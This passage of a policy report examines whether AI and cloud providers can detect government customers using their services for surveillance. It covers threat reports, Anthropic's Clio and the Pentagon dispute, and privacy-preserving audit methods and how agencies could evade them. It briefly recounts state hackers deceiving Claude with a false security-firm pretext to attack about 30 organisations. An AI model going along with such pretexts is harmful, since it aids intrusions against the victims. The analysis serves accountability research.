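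The cases are weaker evidence that a provider can detect surveillance in operation. OpenAI mostly found proposals, code and reports, and could not establish whether anyone had used the proposed tools. An official who keeps such details out of ChatGPT would be much harder to find. OpenAI also doesn't offer its services in China, so it lost little by closing these accounts. It does not seem to have published a case in which it caught a government that was a major customer.

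Anthropic's 2025 threat reports concentrate on hacking, fraud and influence campaigns. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. Anthropic detected the deception from the hackers' activity, but break-ins leave much better evidence than surveillance does. If police told a model that photographs of protesters were photographs of missing children, the model might have no way to tell that this was false.

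### Summaries that staff can read instead

Hosts can also look for misuse without having employees read individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic.
2. Software groups conversations whose notes are similar.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
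4. Staff browse the summaries to see what people are doing.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations and found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy. In safety investigations, a few authorised employees can identify the accounts behind a group of conversations.

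The minimum group size that protects privacy can also hide abuse. A single police force may have too few accounts to get its own summary, and if it does the same work as many other customers, Clio would group it with them. Clio also left out organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stores none of their prompts, and a government could have such an agreement.

OpenAI is developing a way to monitor those customers too. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across requests. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer can see the full alert and choose whether to share the details. Axios' *OpenAI previews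 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the system as an alternative to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

For human rights abuse, such a signal would probably be enough to justify asking a ministry what it is doing, but it would be a weak basis for cutting the ministry off, since nobody at OpenAI could read the evidence. The ministry would also be the only party able to supply the context, much as Italy's agencies controlled the only logs of their use of Paragon's spyware. But if the software worked, OpenAI would still learn more than if it had promised never to look.

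### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, showed how little a model maker may see of a military customer. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, reached the department in March 2025 through other companies' platforms.

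Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor its rules for government customers. Its rules for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that AI enables forms of domestic surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

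Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. According to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't block anything. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the contractual limits on use and no direct view of how the department uses the model.

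Anthropic fought for a ban on mass surveillance but had no way to check whether the Pentagon was complying. It had no obvious way to fix this, because being able to watch for domestic surveillance would have made it look more like the security threat that the Pentagon described. The Pentagon's case at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could get into its models after delivery. The government later abandoned that claim, which helped Anthropic win.

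As the dispute came to a head, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, with a similar limit on domestic surveillance. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, and some of its staff would hold security clearances. OpenAI said that these arrangements would let it, unlike Anthropic, verify independently that the department respected the limits, partly by running its own classifiers. After criticism, it added more explicit wording against deliberately monitoring Americans.

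This arrangement gives OpenAI a much better chance of noticing abuse, but outsiders can't test how well it works, and cleared staff may not be free to report what they see. A classifier would also struggle with the cases most likely to be disputed. If an analyst asked a model to combine location records bought from a data broker, the prompt might not show whether the people in them were Americans or whether the work amounted to mass surveillance.

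Both companies' limits protect Americans. A contract like Anthropic's would not have stopped the department from using Claude to sift through foreigners' calls on a large scale. That use would not have breached the surveillance clause, so a provider checking for breaches would have found none.

The ruling didn't restore the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department planned to stop using Anthropic's products by 30 September and could still choose other suppliers. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes an under secretary insisting that the designation still stood. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that an appeal was expected, and Anthropic was fighting a separate designation in another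 court. Other suppliers have seen that a company can lose a government customer by insisting on such a limit.

### Alibaba's face-recognition instructions

Sometimes a provider can tell what a product is for without reading customers' prompts, because it designed the product for that purpose. In December 2020, the surveillance industry research company IPVM and the New York Times reported that Alibaba Cloud's website explained how customers could detect the faces of Uyghurs and other minorities in images and videos. The feature was part of a service that helped websites screen for material such as pornography.

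Alibaba said that the feature had existed only in a test environment and that no customer had deployed it. The company said it was dismayed to learn that staff had developed it, and that it had removed ethnic labels from its products. The documentation showed that Alibaba had built the capability, but not that any police force had used it.

A general face-matching tool has harmless uses, such as finding missing children, but it is hard to think of a harmless reason to pick Uyghurs out of a crowd. A provider can check for such features by reading its own manuals and the list of labels its software returns, without touching customer content. If Alibaba had released the feature, it might also have been able to count requests for that label in its usage records. Alibaba's management apparently learned of the feature very late, which suggests that nobody had done this basic check, or that whoever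 did it saw no problem.

### Open-weight models on leased GPUs

Abuse monitoring works only if someone other than the customer runs the model. A customer can instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on leased GPUs. Its prompts then go to software it controls, so the provider has billing records and perhaps telemetry, but not the prompts.

The social media tool that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 seems to have worked this way. OpenAI's investigators thought it ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They found out about it only because its developers also used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales pitches.

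Providers don't always monitor the open-weight models they host in the same way either. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for the open-weight gpt-oss models, even when they run on its own Bedrock service. A provider can keep some monitoring when it supplies the model. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, Amazon runs automated classifiers on Nova Forge models that customers deploy on its machine learning platform. It can't run them on a model that a customer brings to a bare machine, and the customers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to bring their own.

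## Can an audit check a customer's use without exposing its data?

When a customer runs its own model on leased machines, the provider has little to go on except billing records and the customer's promise about how it will use them. An audit could test that promise, but most audits of compute providers examine the provider, not its customers. Cryptographers have built tools that can be used to check a narrow claim about secret data without revealing the data, but no provider seems to have used them to check a government customer.

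### What does the auditor see?

People use the word "audit" for at least four different inspections.

| What the auditor sees | Example | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own records | Covington's review for Microsoft | What the customer bought and stored, and what staff wrote about it | What the files contain |
| The provider's procedures | Global Network Initiative assessments | Whether the company has checks and follows them | Abuse by any particular customer |
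| The customer's logs | The Italian committee's search of Paragon's audit register | Which operations the customer carried out | Deleted entries, and the reasons for each operation |
| The customer's content | An inspection by a data protection regulator | Whose data the system holds | Anything the customer keeps elsewhere |

An audit of the provider's records can go further than Microsoft's reviews apparently did. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions with the Israeli military. An auditor could sort these by volume, region and service in an afternoon, then question the account managers about the largest. The filing also lists Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, as a past user of Microsoft's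 cloud. An auditor could have found Landasoft by comparing the customer list with published research on surveillance companies.

### How the Global Network Initiative assesses companies

The Global Network Initiative, which also assesses Ericsson and Nokia, runs the best-established audits of procedures. According to its *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), an outside assessor examines each member company every two to three years. The company picks the assessor from an accredited pool and agrees the cost with it. The assessor reviews the company's policies and, usually, eight cases that show how staff applied them, such as their response to a government's demand for a user's messages. The company may write the first draft of most of the assessment, which the assessor checks and takes responsibility for. Members from outside the industry can propose cases, and the assessor must explain why it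 left any out.

In the 2021/2022 cycle, assessors examined 88 cases at 11 companies and interviewed 114 people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That is about ten people per company, and some of the companies are among the largest in the world.

A company can withhold information to obey the law, keep legal advice confidential, protect its users, honour a contract or guard against competitors. The contract exception matters most for cloud customers, because a government can write secrecy into its lease, as Israel did in the Nimbus terms. The company also reviews the draft twice and can have confidential details removed. The assessor must then state whether it saw enough to do the job. Access has been limited from the start. The Global Network Initiative acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent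 assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that claims of attorney-client privilege had restricted what assessors could see.

The public learns even less, because published reports combine cases and leave some anonymous. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports*, this helps companies keep resisting excessive government demands. The board judges only whether a company is making a good faith effort and improving.

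These assessments were designed to cover government demands for user data or content removal, and a ministry that rents storage makes neither demand. An assessment could still cover a compute lease, because the toolkit strongly suggests including at least two cases about due diligence, but the company and the assessor would have to choose it. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* lists Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare for assessment in the 2024/2025 cycle, but not Amazon. The last review period in that cycle ended on 30 June 2025, five weeks before the Guardian wrote about Unit 8200's archive, though an assessor could have known about the Associated Press's earlier reporting. The results should appear in the organisation's 2025 and 2026 annual reports, according to Aung's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*.

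### What shareholders have asked for

In 2025 Zevin Asset Management, an investment firm, asked Alphabet to commission an independent report on how the company determines whether customers' surveillance, censorship or military work contributes to abuses in conflict areas. The proposal, printed in Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), concerned Alphabet's own process and let the company leave out proprietary information. Even if shareholders had approved it, the report would not have examined customers' data, though The Intercept described it as an audit.

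The proposal won 4.5% of the votes, according to *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, an entry in a database run by PRI, an investor network. Alphabet's founders control just over half of the votes, so if they opposed it, about 9% of the other votes were in favour. A 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to report on gaps in its oversight that could help governments with surveillance and targeting. It won 6.03%, according to PRI.

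Similar proposals do better at Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. By Microsoft's official count, 26.34% of votes in December 2025 supported a report on how well its human rights due diligence works, and 27.48% supported a report on its data operations in human rights hotspots. The second proposal focused on Microsoft's data centre expansion in Saudi Arabia and the risk of state surveillance, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

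The due diligence proposal was due for another vote on 8 December 2026. The proposal, as published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice centre, is a request for Microsoft to assess how well its checks prevent, identify and address misuse. This is a better question than whether the checks exist. To answer it honestly, Microsoft would have to count the abuses its own checks found and those it learned of from outsiders. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that Microsoft's June 2026 summary explains neither the investigators' method nor whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza.

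Such votes are usually advisory, so a company can ignore even a majority. Shareholders may also find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. The SEC is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right to file them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

### Three ways to hide the data from the auditor

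*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits and private access to datasets and user logs among the field's unsolved problems, and warns that many of the proposed tools are speculative. Parts of the technology now work, but mostly on tasks simpler than checking how an intelligence agency uses leased compute.

| Method | Inputs | Output | What leaks | Cost |
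|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private matching | The auditor's list and the customer's list | How many items appear on both | The length of each list | Minutes for 10 million items |
| Sealed hardware | The customer's data, the test and any secret list the test needs | An answer in an agreed form | The running time, and anything a flaw in the test or the chip lets out | Often a few percent more computing |
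| Zero-knowledge proof | The customer's data, plus a fingerprint of it that the auditor holds | Proof that an agreed statement is true | Roughly how much data there is | Often thousands of times the original computing |

Online platforms already find known child abuse images by computing a short code, called a fingerprint, from each file's contents and comparing it with a list from child protection organisations. This method can't recognise a new wiretap recording, because its fingerprint won't be on the list. It could check for known people, for example by testing whether a police database contains any of 1,000 journalists' phone numbers.

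The two sides can't safely exchange ordinary fingerprints of the numbers. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and one modern GPU can fingerprint them all in about a second, so either side could work out the other's list. Private set intersection, which could also help providers find shared customers, adds a secret on each side:

1. The auditor turns each journalist's number x into a scrambled value H(x), raises it to a secret power a and sends the results to the police.
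2. The police raise each value to their own secret power b, shuffle the results and return them.
3. The police also send H(y)^b for every number y in their database.
4. The auditor raises those values to the power a and counts the matches.

If x and y are the same number, both routes produce the same value, H(x)^(ab). Recovering a number from its value is impractical. Because the police shuffle the results, the auditor learns how many journalists are in the database but not which ones. At 50 microseconds per calculation, one processor core could handle a database of 10 million numbers in about 17 minutes. However, an auditor who submitted a single number would learn whether that person was in the database, which would be useful to a criminal. The police would therefore want a minimum list size and some control over who could submit lists.

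A feature Apple introduced in 2024 lets an iPhone look up an incoming caller in a company's database without revealing the number to the company. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it can't read. The feature is among the most advanced related systems in everyday use.

Sealed hardware can answer more complicated questions. It relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts its memory and signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded:

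1. The auditor writes a test, and both sides read the code and agree on its fingerprint.
2. The provider starts the test in a protected virtual machine.
3. Both sides check the processor's signature. The customer then sends the key to its data, and the auditor sends any secret list.
4. The test runs, releases one signed answer in the agreed form, and shuts down.

Running language models inside protected hardware on Nvidia's H100 chips usually slows them by less than 7%. In 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge built Attestable Audits, a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, keeping the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the model's owner. An auditor could test a ministry's database in much the same way.

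Both sides have to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys this way and could then forge a signature for a program that had never run in a protected machine. The customer therefore shouldn't run the test on its own premises, where it could forge the result. If the provider hosts the machine, the customer has to trust the provider not to attack it.

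Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The customer does the calculation itself and proves that it did so correctly:

1. The customer gives the auditor a fingerprint of its whole database, which commits it to that data.
2. Both sides agree on a way to write the statement as a long series of equations that can all hold only if it is true.
3. The customer's computer solves the equations with the real data and mixes in random numbers to hide it.
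4. The auditor checks the solution at a few random points. The method spreads any error across nearly all the points, so a false claim almost certainly fails.

In 2025 Google released software that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. A phone can produce the proof in about a second. PoneglyphDB, a research system from the same year, comes closer to what an auditor would need because it proves that the answer to a database query is correct without revealing the database. Its developers tested it on tables of up to a few hundred thousand rows, and the proofs took minutes.

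If Unit 8200 met its goal of a million calls an hour, the table would grow by 720 million rows a month. If a proof over 240,000 rows took ten minutes and the time grew in proportion, one machine would need about three weeks to cover a month of calls, and 21 machines could do it in a day. A ministry could afford that. But the proof would cover only a table of phone numbers and times. Proving anything about the recordings, such as which language people were speaking, would take vastly more computation.

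### Testing for calls that no warrant covers

Sealed hardware is the best way for an auditor to check whether a police database holds calls of people not named in any warrant, because the calls and the warrants are both secret and may belong to different institutions.

The auditor has to write the test, since a program from the police could print "no" whatever the data showed. The police need to read the code before it runs, because a dishonest auditor could write it to hide names in the answer. The courts that issued the warrants should supply the list of names and sign it electronically, so that the police can't add names afterwards.

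The question needs rewording before anyone can program it. Nearly every lawful wiretap also records people whom no warrant names, because suspects talk to other people. A test that looked for any such person would say "yes" to almost every police force. The auditor should therefore count calls in which neither phone number was under a warrant on the day:

Share without a warrant = calls with neither number under warrant ÷ all calls in the database

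The test could return "yes" if that share exceeds 1%, to allow for typing errors and reassigned numbers. A force that taps 5,000 people who each make 20 calls a day collects 3 million calls a month. If its database holds 720 million calls from that month, the share is above 99%, so even a much higher threshold would give the same result.

If the answer is "yes", the auditor learns that the police hold many calls intercepted without individual court approval, but not whose calls they are or whether anyone broke the law. Britain, for example, lets its intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications in bulk under general warrants, and a military administration may not need warrants at all. The provider could still use the answer to demand the legal basis for the interception, or to suspend the service if the contract bans mass surveillance.

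A "no" can mislead if one warrant covers a whole town, so the test should also report whether the list includes more than, say, one resident in 1,000. The two sides should also limit how often the test runs, because an auditor could remove one name from the list each time and find out whether the database holds that person's calls.

The police could also give the program a different database, containing only a small set of calls that all have warrants. The processor's signature would still show that the right program ran. The provider can make this much harder. It stores the encrypted files, so it could fingerprint every file in the customer's account and give the fingerprints to the sealed program, which would check that it had opened all of them. The total size of the files should also match the storage bill. Looking up the phone numbers for 720 million calls would take well under an hour,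 but reading an 8,000-terabyte archive at 10 gigabytes per second would take about nine days.

The police could still evade the audit by changing the phone numbers in the call records beforehand, and only the phone company's records would expose that. Where the state has direct access to the network, the phone company may have no such records. The police could also encrypt recordings a second time so that they look like random data, though the program could report how much it couldn't read. Or they could keep the archive with another provider. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive off Azure within days of the Guardian's report, so if an audit were announced a month ahead, the account might be empty by the time it took place.

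### A willing customer and an exact question

These audits work only if the customer hands over its key or computes the proof itself. Both sides must also accept the auditor. In Italy, the agencies refused to let Paragon inspect their use, which ended the matter. A security-cleared expert from a court, or from a country both sides trust, would be more likely to be accepted than the seller's engineers.

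The auditor's question must be exact enough to program, and "Does this system violate human rights?" is too vague. In Delhi, an auditor could ask whether every face the police search for belongs to a child on the official register of missing persons. That test would have detected the change from searching for children to searching for protesters, provided the police ran it on their real search list. It would not determine whether scanning the protesters was proportionate, which is the question before India's Supreme Court.

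### Does a refusal count as evidence?

Under the international standards against money laundering, a bank that can't complete its checks on a customer should turn the customer away or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the case as suspicious.

Weapons inspectors have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from obstruction. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which refused. In April the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board also had physical evidence from inspectors' samples, which contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. Such conclusions can be wrong. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s helped persuade the American and British governments that it was hiding banned weapons, but searchers found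 no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

A refusal is weak evidence of abuse if many innocent customers would also refuse. In the earlier example, 10 of 500 police, military and intelligence customers run repressive systems. Suppose 9 of those 10 refuse an ordinary audit of their files, and so do 294 of the 490 innocent agencies, because they have legitimate secrets. Only 3% of the refusals come from abusers, barely above the 2% base rate. If a sealed test with a yes-or-no answer cut the innocent refusals to 49 and the 9 abusers still refused, about 16% would come from abusers. The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should offer the least intrusive audit it can. An abuser may accept the audit and present a false database, so checking that the data is genuine is as important as offering a less intrusive audit.

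Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country under inspection may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but if it restricts access it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts another way. A provider could ask the same of an agency that rejects an audit. The agency might propose a different auditor or a narrower question. If it proposes nothing, the provider has good reason to freeze new capacity, and to suspend the service in question if there is also a credible outside report of abuse. The contract needs to include these terms from the start, because a customer that never agreed to audits does not breach the contract by refusing one.
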